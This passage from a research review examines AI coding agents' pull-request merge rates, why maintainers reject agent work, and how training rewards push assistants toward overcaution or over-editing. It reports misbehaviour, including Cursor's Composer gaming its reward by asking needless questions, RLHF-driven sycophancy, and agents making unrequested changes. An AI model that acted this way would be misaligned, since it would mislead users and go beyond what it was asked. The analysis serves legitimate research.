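Reviewers' standards for merging can also change. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents, along with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so a rise in merge rates may only mean that maintainers have become less strict.

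Human-written code can contain mistakes even after a project has merged it. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged. Cognition often found subtle faults when it checked the original code, including a security hole that it reported to the maintainers.

### Refactoring compared with fixes and features

Few studies report a separate merge rate for agents' refactoring, but *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) does. In Android projects, maintainers merged all the translation changes and 75% of the bug fixes, but smaller shares of the refactorings and new features. In iOS projects, merge rates varied little by type of change.

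Other studies mostly show that maintainers accept routine work more often. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that they merged 84% of chores and 82% of documentation changes, but only 66% of new features and 55% of performance improvements. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher rates for documentation and build settings than for features and fixes. These studies can't separate the effect of the work's quality from the effect of how strictly people check it. A reviewer can probably approve a corrected sentence in a manual much faster than a new feature or a refactoring that might have changed the program's behavior.

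*Agentic Refactoring* reports a merge rate of 86.9%, but this covers all 12,256 Java pull requests in the study, including those without refactoring. The study therefore can't show whether maintainers merged refactoring more or less often than other work. Codex wrote 94% of the pull requests.

In many of these cases, maintainers didn't make a separate decision about the refactoring. Of the refactorings, 36.6% were in commits whose messages didn't say they were refactoring. The true share is probably higher, because the search counted common words like "fix" and "add" as signs of refactoring, so a commit labeled "Fix crash" that also renamed a function would have counted as openly refactoring. When a maintainer merges a fix with refactoring mixed in, the merge doesn't show whether they wanted both, put up with the refactoring to get the fix, or never noticed it.

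An older experiment, *Proactive Empirical Assessment of New Language Feature Adoption via Automated Refactoring* (2018), tested refactoring on its own. The researchers used a conventional tool to make Java projects use a newer language feature, and sent the changes to the maintainers as 19 pull requests. The maintainers merged four, refused ten, and hadn't decided on the other five when the study ended. The refused pull requests were larger on average and went to more popular projects, and it isn't clear that they were refused because of their content. The sample is too small to show much about how often maintainers merge refactoring in general, but it does show that they may refuse even a routine change made by a reliable tool.

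### Why maintainers refuse pull requests

Peralta and colleagues also read 353 agent pull requests that maintainers had refused. In 35.7% of them, the agent had clearly failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were refused for workflow reasons: someone else had already done the work, the discussion had gone quiet, or the pull request was only a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

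Peralta and colleagues conclude that refusals greatly overstate how often agents fail. But the agent had failed in 53% of the refusals that were explained, and the unexplained third could include many bad patches that maintainers closed without comment. The study's categories also don't clearly cover a patch that works but is poorly designed.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* attributes only 4.4% of a sample of 92 refusals to a poor technical approach or poor code quality. More often, the project had moved on or the pull request was too complex. By contrast, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which the main reason was code that didn't work. That study looked at refused pull requests with review comments. Reviewers are more likely to comment when they find a fault, so researchers who include refusals without comments will find fewer technical reasons.

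Large pull requests are a particular problem for agents. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request that maintainers refused because of its size came from an agent. In one case, the developer decided to split the work into smaller pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites another study in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them.

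Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' pull requests were about the same size as humans', with medians of 90 and 88 changed lines, and that agents typically changed fewer files. The number of files had no clear link to merging, but each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of a merge. Perhaps pull requests with more commits are harder to review, or difficult reviews lead to more commits because the author has to keep making corrections.

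Some maintainers reject a pull request because an AI wrote it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* lists a lack of confidence in AI-generated code as one of the rejection reasons it found only for agents' pull requests, though this reason was very rare.

Projects also differ a lot in how often they accept agents' work. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 41% of the big-data projects merged every performance fix they received from an agent, and 49% merged none. Some projects may have a firm policy for or against such changes. But many may have received only one fix, in which case they could only have merged all or none.

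### How often developers undo an agent's work

None of these studies measures how often developers undo a change because the agent did more than it was asked. The closest evidence covers corrections and deletions in general.

*Agentic Refactoring* cites earlier research in which 45.1% of agents' pull requests needed further changes after review, most often to fix bugs, refactor code or improve documentation. The refactoring could have meant undoing a restructuring that nobody wanted or cleaning up a design the agent had left messy. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers usually stepped in over missing tests, settings or the project's conventions. Those are mostly things an agent failed to do, so they don't suggest that overreach was the main complaint.

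Pham and Ghaleb found that 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents introduced in pull requests were later removed, compared with 4.1% of those that humans introduced. The removed ones had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent introduced them and 34 days if a human did.

This could mean that agents add more code that people don't want. Pham and Ghaleb suggest another explanation, that agents do more work on tests and documentation, where code changes often. In one of their examples, a function in a documentation-related pull request lasted only two days. Agents may also do more of their work in projects that are changing quickly. Still, more than 92% of the agents' functions and classes survived at least until the end of the study.

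Undone merges aren't a reliable measure either. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) leaves them out of its main results because developers may undo a change that had no defect as part of a redesign or other maintenance. If the shop's programmer removes a shared price function in June, the project's history may not show whether the assistant was wrong to add it in May or the shop's needs changed.

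To measure overreach, researchers would need to identify which of the agent's changes went beyond the user's original request, then check whether the user removed them and why. They would also need to count the unrequested changes that users were glad to keep.

### Acceptance as evidence about design

Suppose the assistant opens a separate pull request to combine the shop's three price calculations, and the owner closes it without comment. The owner may have found a mistake in how it rounds tax. They may also have had no time to review it that week, not wanted to change the invoice program without asking the accountant, or just preferred the existing code. Only the first reason is clearly a fault in the proposed code, but the project's record would look the same in every case.

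A merge is also weak evidence that the design improved. In *Agentic Refactoring*, the commits that openly refactored code made some classes a little smaller and simpler, but the typical commit didn't change the number of code smells. These measurements would miss some real benefits, such as clearer names. Only 1.1% of these refactoring commits were mainly meant to remove duplication, compared with 13.7% of human refactorings in an older study, so agents may rarely attempt changes like the shop's merge.

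Whether a design change is worthwhile also depends on what happens after the decision. If the owner needs an hour to review the merged price calculations, and each later price change then takes 20 minutes less, the merge recovers that hour after three price changes. The owner should probably accept the merge if the shop changes its prices every month, but refusing is sensible if prices change once every two years, because recovering the hour would take six years. The owner has to decide before knowing how often prices will change.

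A patch that follows a bad design is often easier to accept than one that tries to improve it. The checkout-only discount is a few lines long, and the owner can check it with a single order. An assistant that always made this kind of patch could have an excellent merge rate while the shop's prices became less consistent. That is a serious problem if a company uses merges to train its models.

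## How does feedback train assistants toward caution or overreach?

Some companies train assistants on what users accept, as well as on test results, ratings from people or other models, and human-written code. Each kind of feedback favors different habits. The evidence comes mostly from companies' descriptions of their own products and from experiments on small models, and little of it concerns design directly.

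### Acceptance

Suppose an assistant earns a reward of a when the user accepts a suggestion, loses b when the user rejects one, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

pa − (1 − p)b

This is above 0 only when p > b/(a + b). A model that maximizes the reward will show nothing when p is lower.

In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use this reasoning to explain how they trained Tab, the model in the Cursor editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Their actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the option of jumping to other places in the code.

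The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. If they used to accept 30 out of 100, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

GitHub reports a similar pattern for its own next-edit model. After developers complained that it showed too many suggestions, the November release showed them 24.5% less often than the previous version, and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. Multiplying the two suggests that users accepted about 4% fewer suggestions overall, even though they accepted a larger share of those they saw.

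This makes sense for small edits, because a wrong suggestion interrupts someone who is typing. It works badly for a redesign. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the shop's owner would accept a proposal to merge the three price calculations. With Cursor's example values, the proposal's expected reward is 0.15 × 0.75 − 0.85 × 0.25, or −0.10, so the assistant should not make it. But if the merge would save 20 hours of work over the years, and turning it down takes the owner ten minutes, the proposal would save three hours on average and waste less than ten minutes.

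The example reward suppresses the proposal because it gives 0.75 to any accepted suggestion, whether it corrects a misspelled name or saves 20 hours. Giving larger suggestions a higher reward wouldn't fix this, because size is a poor measure of value, and a good merge might make the program shorter.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) want OpenAI's code reviewer to make a comment only when its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. If a correct comment has benefit S, checking it takes effort V and a false alarm does further harm F, the comment is worth making when its probability of being correct is above (V + F)/(S + F).

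Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes (V) and a false alarm wastes another 20 (F). A comment that would save half an hour then needs a 60% chance of being correct, while one that would save 20 hours needs only about 2.5%. This rule works much better for design problems, but somebody has to estimate the savings, which depend on how the program will change. OpenAI's team also accepted that the reviewer would miss some real bugs, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

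Acceptance also depends on the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to be more likely to accept new ones. A model could therefore raise its reward a little by showing more suggestions to users who accept them readily and fewer to users who don't, without writing better code.

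### When questions are free

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

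Composer is the clearest published example of user feedback making a coding agent too cautious. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made. At one point, the model learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

The acceptance formula shows why this happens. If a question scores 0, the agent should ask when an edit has less than a 25% chance of acceptance. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, that threshold falls to 20%. If the penalty is 0.25, the same as for a rejected edit, the agent should never ask.

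A fixed penalty for asking questions applies equally to useful and useless ones. Asking the shop's owner whether the invoices round tax differently on purpose could prevent months of wrong invoices, while asking what to call a variable wastes the owner's time. Jackson and colleagues do want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests. To train it to ask useful questions, they would need to judge whether the answer to a question changed what the agent should do.

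### Passing tests

A reward that depends only on tests doesn't penalize extra code, which explains why training wouldn't remove over-editing. But in an experiment in *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), over-editing got worse during training, and the missing penalty alone doesn't explain that.

Researchers trained small models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Each model wrote several repairs for each buggy program, and training made the repairs that scored above the group's average more likely. When they were rewarded only for correctness, the models fixed more bugs as training went on, but they also rewrote more of the code.

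The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. A repair counts as small if it changes no more lines than the reference repair.

| Reward used in training | Python: correct | Python: correct and small | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86% | 61% | 57% | 37% |
| Correctness only | 90% | 47% | 68% | 8% |
| Correctness with an edit penalty | 91% | 82% | 69% | 68% |

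In Verilog, 64% of the untrained model's correct repairs were small. After training on correctness alone, only 12% were.

Ke and colleagues think the model learned to make large changes until something worked, instead of finding the bug. In one of their examples, a function should round halves away from zero but does the opposite. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the whole function and introduced new mistakes, while the one trained with an edit penalty only swapped the two rounding operations.

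The training algorithm, GRPO, may also have contributed. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study that found GRPO artificially lengthens a model's answers, especially wrong ones, but notes that the study didn't look at code quality. Ke and colleagues used a version of GRPO with the edit penalty, and the repairs stayed small, so the right reward can evidently overcome any such effect.

Companies also use tests to train agents for larger tasks. For Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent remove a feature from a working project, then trained the model to rebuild it, with the project's tests as the reward. If the reward depended only on those tests, it would be the same whether or not the rebuilt feature followed the project's conventions. But Ke and colleagues' experiments cover only single pieces of code, so they don't show whether test-based rewards teach agents to restructure whole projects.

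### A reward that charges for extra edits

Zhu and colleagues measured how much models over-edit and also tried to train a model not to. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4,141 programs with one to ten planted bugs each. They compared four training methods, testing each on the kinds of bugs used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also checked whether training had damaged the model's general coding ability, using a benchmark on which it scored 32.6% before training.

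| Method | What the model learned from | Familiar bugs fixed | New bugs fixed | Excess edit distance on new bugs | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The known smallest repair | 93% | 46% | −0.01 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | The three smallest of its own working repairs | 78% | 78% | 0.11 | −6.9 points |
| Direct preference optimization | Its smallest working repair, marked as better than its largest | 75% | 79% | 0.09 | −4.6 points |
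| Reinforcement learning | A reward for each of 16 repairs it wrote | 80% | 78% | 0.05 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to undo the specific bugs in its training data. Its edits to new bugs were tiny on average, but that average includes only the 46% of programs it fixed. Reinforcement learning was best at combining working repairs and small edits while preserving the model's existing abilities.

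The reward for a repair M that passes the tests is:

r(M) = 0.1 − e(M)

Here e(M) is the excess edit distance. A repair that fails gets −0.2 regardless of its size. A working repair therefore scores below a failed one when its excess is above 0.3. For a function of 100 tokens with one wrong token, the rewards are:

| Repair | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the token | 0 | 0.10 |
| Corrects it and replaces 5 others | 0.05 | 0.05 |
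| Corrects it and replaces 19 others | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Leaves the bug in place | Any | −0.20 |
| Corrects it and adds 50 tokens of checks | 0.33 | −0.23 |

In this function, 44 added tokens are enough to make a working repair score lower than leaving the bug alone. GPT-5.4's working repairs in the earlier measurements had an average excess of 0.39, so their average reward under this formula would be −0.29.

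In principle, this reward could teach a model to fail. Suppose 8 of the 16 repairs fail and the other 8 work but have an excess of 0.4. The failures score −0.2 and the working repairs score −0.3, so the failures are above the group's average and training makes them more likely. The reward doesn't seem to have done much harm in this experiment, probably because the model rarely made such large edits. In a version with one bug per program, its working repairs had an average excess of 0.089 before training and 0.024 afterward, and it fixed about as many bugs after training as before. The reward would be riskier for a model that over-edits as heavily as GPT-5.4.

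Zhu and colleagues also tried different rewards with the same model. With a reward for correctness alone, it fixed 73.5% of the programs with new kinds of bugs, and its working repairs had an average excess of 0.189. With the edit penalty added, it fixed 78.2% and the excess fell to 0.050. The gain in fixes is 19 programs out of 400, so some of it could be luck, but the drop in excess is large.

A reward based only on edit size did almost as well, with 77.5% fixed and an excess of 0.070. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they built the programs. When a program is a few tokens away from a correct version, an edit that matches the size and position of the known fix almost always works, but this is rarely true of real tasks.

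The habit of minimal editing carried over to real bugs in Java, which wasn't part of the training. The small model's excess editing fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of bugs it fixed barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model worked nearly as well. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe minimal editing as a style preference that a model can learn without new coding skills.

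### Why an edit penalty works against redesigns

A general preference for small edits may be a problem when a larger edit is justified. Suppose the shop's three price calculations contain 300 tokens. The smallest discount patch adds 10 tokens, and merging the calculations changes 160 without making the code longer. The merge has an excess of about 0.50, so even if it works perfectly, Zhu and colleagues' formula gives it a reward of −0.40, which is lower than the −0.20 for a broken discount patch.

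Using an approved merge as the reference patch wouldn't solve this. The merge would have an excess of 0 and get a reward of 0.10. But a patch that added the discount only at the checkout would be so much smaller than the reference that its excess would be about −0.50, and it would get 0.60 if it passed the tests. As defined, the formula always gives the highest reward to the smallest patch that passes. The merge would get the higher reward only if the smaller patch failed a test, but if both patches compute the same prices, the smaller one will pass any test of today's behavior that the merge passes.

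The formula also has no term for how much work the next price change will take, or for whether the user asked for the merge. Zhu and colleagues meant their reward only for local repairs, where the existing design isn't in question. They didn't test whether a model trained this way becomes reluctant to restructure code even when a user asks it to.

An edit penalty can still allow an assistant to point out problems. This one counts changed code and ignores comments, so it wouldn't penalize a note about the duplicated calculations. But the training wouldn't reward the note either, so it doesn't encourage the model to write one.

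Ke and colleagues' penalty is gentler. A failed repair scores 0 and a correct one scores 1, minus at most 0.05 for its size, so a large working repair always scores far above a failure. They compare each correct repair with the model's other correct repairs to the same program, so they don't need to know the smallest possible repair. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the model's repairs to that program are correct, although removing this condition hardly changed the results.

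Given ten attempts at each Python program, their smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters, fixed 81% after training with the penalty, compared with 86% before any training. This may be because its attempts became too similar. A justified redesign would also get the lowest score among the correct answers, because the penalty depends only on the size of the change.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, built a preference for existing code into supervised fine-tuning. They compared 1,535 buggy programs with their corrected versions and gave double weight to the parts that stayed the same. On real Java bugs, adding the extra weight raised one model's success rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and reduced the average size of its working patches from 111 changed characters to 81.

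Quadrupling the weight lowered the success rate to 8.2% and lengthened the patches to 107 characters, apparently because the model learned to copy at the expense of learning to repair. Yang and colleagues also point out that each bug came with only one corrected version, so their method gives too little credit to other good repairs. It would also give too little credit to a better design that differed from the corrected version.

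### Ratings can reward agreement

Companies also train assistants on human preferences. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raters may prefer an answer partly because it agrees with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues examined comparisons Anthropic had collected and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models sometimes made answers more agreeable and less truthful, a habit researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

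A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training usually also penalizes moving away from the assistant's original behavior, with strength β. The best strategy under that penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, the odds become about 58 times higher, so an assistant that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time. Real training moves toward this optimum but doesn't reach it exactly.

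*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then makes the model more agreeable, and proposes a change to training that prevents this increase in agreeableness. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more preference data can't solve the problem, because a choice between two answers doesn't show why the rater made it.

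These studies concern conversation in general, so their relevance to software design is an inference. Training on agreeable answers favors whatever the user already believes, whether that means keeping a design or replacing it. An agreeable assistant would copy the price calculation into a new gift-order page without objecting if the shop's owner suggested it, and would also help the owner needlessly rewrite a design that works well.

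### Do raters prefer longer code?

There is good evidence that length affects ratings of text. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites research that found much of the reward improvement during preference training came from longer answers, and traced this to the reward models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the five AI graders tended to prefer answers padded with filler, but Claude slightly penalized the padding.

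Appearances can also sway AI graders of code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) replaced variable names with random letters, which would probably make the code harder for people to read, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluate it. When the random names had two or more letters, the model judged the code more favorably than the human-written original, whether or not the code was correct. The researchers suggest that long names may look sophisticated to the grader.

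GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of the reinforcement learning for its code completion product produced longer suggestions with too many comments, so the team had to penalize unnecessary comments.

Human preferences about edits depend on what people are asked to judge. In Zhu and colleagues' study, three developers nearly always found the smaller repair easier to review and more faithful to the original. In Yang and colleagues' study, three computer scientists also tended to prefer patches with fewer changed characters, but the researchers had told them to prefer patches without unnecessary changes. By contrast, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that developers seem to treat edits as a chance to improve the code. They valued clearer structure and readability, which AI graders gave too little weight.

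These results are compatible, because a developer can find a small patch easier to review and still like a patch that leaves the code clearer. A company that asks raters only which answer is better might therefore reward unrequested cleanups, while one that asks which answer stays within the request would probably reward restraint. Raters also won't have to maintain the code, so their judgment of a new design is partly a guess.

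### Learning from what developers did

Models also learn by imitating human code, and the developers in Tian and colleagues' comparison often refactored while fixing bugs. A model that imitates such patches could learn to restructure nearby code when it fixes a bug. This is a plausible cause of overreach, but none of the training experiments here compares models trained on patches that mix fixes with refactoring to models trained on patches that keep them separate.

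Imitation can also make a model too cautious. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests from inside the company. The model tended not to change unfinished code, often did nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model without that training.

GitHub attributes the model's reluctance to edit to its training data. A pull request shows the finished change, but not the order in which the developer made the edits or the attempts they abandoned. The team then recorded volunteers as they edited code, and a model trained on those recordings did better. A smaller set of good recordings was also more useful than a larger, less carefully chosen one. This model predicts a programmer's next few keystrokes, so its reluctance to edit is weak evidence of whether an agent would propose a new design.

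Pull requests can also leave out the questions a programmer asked before changing a design. A careful programmer might call the accountant before combining the shop's price calculations, but the patch would contain only the combined code. A model that imitates the patch learns to make the change without learning to ask first.

GitHub's developers also disagreed, with some finding the next-edit model too eager and others wanting it to suggest more. The company trained the model to be more restrained by adding examples where the right response was to suggest nothing. A single default will still be too cautious for some users and too eager for others.

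### Which way each signal pushes

| Signal | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | Fewer and safer suggestions, and few ambitious redesigns | Companies measured the first effect; the second follows from the formula |
| Penalties for bad edits but not for questions | Too many questions and too few edits | Cursor observed this in Composer |
| Tests alone | More over-editing | Measured in small models repairing short programs |
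| Tests with an edit penalty | Small patches, including where a redesign would be better | The first effect is measured; the second follows from the formula |
| Human ratings | Agreement with the user's plan | Measured in conversation, inferred for design |
| AI ratings | Often longer or more elaborate answers | Measured for text and variable names; graders differ |
| Imitation of human patches | Caution or tangled refactoring, depending on the data | GitHub observed the caution; the refactoring is inferred |

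Companies combine several of these signals and seldom publish the mix. If an assistant rewrites too much or never objects to a bad design, outsiders usually can't tell which signal caused the behavior.

Most of these signals also arrive before anyone has tried to build on the new code. GitHub found that focusing on acceptance could favor many short, simple suggestions, so it now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code. Cursor tracks whether Composer's edits persist. Both measures are somewhat delayed, so they catch code that a user accepts and soon deletes.

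Counting retained characters still undervalues some design improvements. An assistant that writes the student discount calculation separately in three places gets credit for all three copies, while one that replaces three existing calculations with a single one gets credit only for the new code.

A better measure would be how much work later changes take, but this feedback arrives slowly. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, or more than 400 versions in three months. The version that proposed a merge will have been replaced long before anyone knows whether the merge made price changes easier. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on the behavior of older versions makes it easier to push a habit too far. Feedback that takes months is therefore probably more useful for checking a training method than for updating a model.

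Researchers could get the answer sooner in a simulated project. They could make two copies of the shop's code, merge the price calculations in one, and then have the same agent carry out the same ten requests in both. Whether the merge was worthwhile would depend on how many of the requests change prices, so they should take the requests from the histories of real projects.

This would also be harder to cheat than a direct score for code quality. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can improve a complexity score by splitting code into artificially small functions. Splitting the shop's price calculation into twenty pieces might improve that score, but it would help in the simulated project only if it made the next price change easier.

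## What are assistants told about existing designs, and do they comply?

Training gives an assistant its habits, but companies and users can also instruct it on how to treat existing code. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of what they ask of their models, and researchers have tested a few similar instructions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026), a long description of how it wants them to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw and because training on even a narrow rule can have broad effects. By that logic, training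 Claude never to touch code outside a request might also teach it not to mention problems there.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025; October 27, 2025 version), tells its models to obey users and developers except in certain harmful cases, and to limit the damage from their own mistakes by controlling side effects and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

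OpenAI gives more specific advice about code in its guides for developers. An undated guide for the GPT-5.3-Codex model includes a full prompt for the Codex agent. A newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, contains shorter prompts that developers can add to their own products if they notice a particular problem.

| | Askell and colleagues, January 2026 | OpenAI, for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, for GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
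| Existing patterns | Respect unstated preferences, such as the project's programming language | Follow them, and give a reason for any departure | Reuse existing code if the result stays correct |
| Unrequested changes | Point out other bugs, but don't necessarily fix them | Extract shared code instead of duplicating it; list postponed refactoring as an optional next step | Avoid needless abstraction; preserve existing behavior when merging code |
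| New and old projects | No separate advice | Design bold new web pages, but keep an existing site's style | Developers should describe the project's conventions |
| Disagreement | Voice concerns, then do it the user's way | Explain departures from convention | Flag assumptions and decisions |
| Asking first | Ask if the request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more than necessary | Ask only if truly blocked | Ask if the scope changes a lot, the user must decide something, or an action is irreversible |

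In the shop's case, Anthropic's advice suggests that Claude should add the discount at the checkout and mention the other two price calculations. If the owner wanted a gift-order page with its own copy of the calculation, Claude should explain the risk and then write the page as asked.

OpenAI's older prompt is harder to apply to the shop. An agent that follows existing patterns would edit only the checkout's own calculation. But OpenAI also tells the agent to extract shared code, which favors merging the calculations, and to keep behavior consistent across the whole application, which favors giving students the discount on phone orders too. The agent would have to choose without asking, because it can proceed without an answer. OpenAI tuned this prompt partly for a "bias for action" and acknowledges that users may want more clarification.

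The GPT-6.2 prompts work better for the merge. An agent that preserves the behavior other code relies on should notice that the invoice program rounds tax differently. Merging the calculations would also change the task's scope enough to justify a question. But OpenAI also suggests a prompt telling agents to take a next step themselves instead of ending by proposing it, as long as the step is authorized and within the task's scope. This could encourage overreach, because an agent that considers the merge part of the task might make it instead of proposing it.

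OpenAI also describes how an agent can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could then finish the checkout discount while the owner calls the accountant, so the question would delay only the merge.

Anthropic may cover code in more detail elsewhere. Askell and colleagues say the company also has more specific guidelines, which can include advice on good coding practices, and that it may use some mainly in training without publishing them widely.

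Outsiders can't easily check how well the models comply. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. OpenAI publishes tests of compliance with the Model Spec, but these cover only text conversations, and it measures agents' behavior internally.

Independent tests give mixed results. In Parikh's small experiment, Claude Code always pointed out that the project's documentation contradicted the user, and Codex never did. This fits Anthropic's request that Claude voice its concerns, but the two products differ in many other ways that could explain the result. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, however, Claude models mentioned few of the security flaws they copied. They may not have detected the others, in which case an instruction to point out bugs wouldn't have helped.

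### An instruction to preserve the code

Zhu and colleagues tested a preservation instruction by giving each model the same buggy functions with and without it. The ordinary request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

The instruction reduced excess edit distance in all 50 model settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. In a function of 100 tokens with one wrong token, that is like needlessly replacing about 13 other tokens instead of 19 or 20. The repairs also added 27% less complexity, measured by how hard branches and nesting make the code to follow.

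The models also repaired slightly more functions. The share rose by 2.3 percentage points on average, or about 9 functions out of 400, and it rose in 40 of the 50 settings. The effect persisted when Zhu and colleagues reworded the instruction. Smaller open models went from repairing 79% of functions to 83%, and their excess fell from 0.176 to 0.121.

The instruction helped most with the models that over-edited most. GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.30 to 0.16, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small repairs, hardly changed. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5's excess was more than twice that of Opus 4.7 without it. A user who wants small edits may therefore gain more from switching models than from adding a sentence to the prompt.

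Zhu and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a model treat the existing code as something to preserve rather than improve. But the instruction may have worked partly by offsetting the word "complete" in the ordinary request, so the effect could be smaller if the request were only for a fix.

The experiment doesn't show how the instruction affects silent deference, because none of the functions needed a new design. A model told to preserve code might become less likely to criticize it. A user could guard against this by adding Anthropic's rule that the model should point out other problems without necessarily fixing them.

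### Why the instruction seems to fail in whole projects

Luo and colleagues concluded that such instructions barely affect the size of patches in whole projects. They grouped AI systems by how their prompts treated patch size, then compared the systems' successful patches for SWE-bench Verified problems with the developers' own.

| Instruction about size | Average extra changes compared with developers' patches |
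|---|---|
| Explicit | 209% |
| Only implied | 50% |
| None | 191% |

This comparison is much weaker than Zhu and colleagues' experiment because it doesn't test the same system with and without the instruction. The systems also used different models and worked in different ways. A team whose agent writes bloated patches has more reason to ask for small ones, so an explicit instruction could appear useless even if it helped. Luo and colleagues describe the results only as associations.

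A few systems could also strongly affect the averages. The published figures add up only if the comparison left out the four systems with the longest patches, which leaves 24 systems in three groups. One of the remaining systems, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, made 691% more changes than the developers.

The two teams also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues measured changes inside one function and ignored comments, while Luo and colleagues counted changed lines in the whole patch, including tests and leftover scripts. Suppose an agent writes 20 lines of code and 80 lines of tests. An instruction that shortens the code by a third but doesn't affect the tests would shrink the whole patch by only about 7%. This may explain much of the disagreement, since Goel and colleagues found that most of the agents' extra blocks on the same benchmark were tests.

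Luo and colleagues think patch size depends far more on how a system works than on the wording of its prompt. Systems that revised their patches repeatedly made 406% more changes than developers, while systems that didn't made 96% more. But if you picked one patch from each group at random, the one from the system that revised its work would be larger only about 60% of the time. Revision may also not be the cause of the difference, because harder problems may need both more revision and longer patches.

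To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same projects with and without the instruction, and count code and tests separately. Goel and colleagues drafted prompts for an experiment on reducing unneeded edits but didn't run it.

### Project rule files

Users can avoid repeating an instruction by putting it in a file that the agent loads automatically. Codex looks for files named AGENTS.md in the user's settings folder and in each project folder from the top level down to the one where it is working. It adds their contents to the conversation before the user's request. If two files conflict, the one closer to the current folder takes priority. The shop could keep general rules at the top level and put a note about rounding in the invoice program's folder.

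OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends using the file for conventions, constraints and things the agent must not do. It says a short, accurate file is more useful than a long one full of vague rules, and suggests adding a rule when the agent repeats a mistake. In one example, the user sets limits for a single task by asking Codex to keep a bug fix minimal and leave the program's interface to other software unchanged.

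A rule file can give every later agent the accountant's reason for the invoice rounding. But somebody has to think to write it down, and somebody has to remove it if the requirement changes.

OpenAI says it has trained its Codex model to follow rule files closely, but its guide gives no figures. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents wrote less secure code near unsafe examples even when the prompt warned them about bugs, which suggests that existing code can outweigh a written instruction. This is only indirect evidence about rule files, but it is relevant because an agent also receives a rule file as text to weigh against the code.

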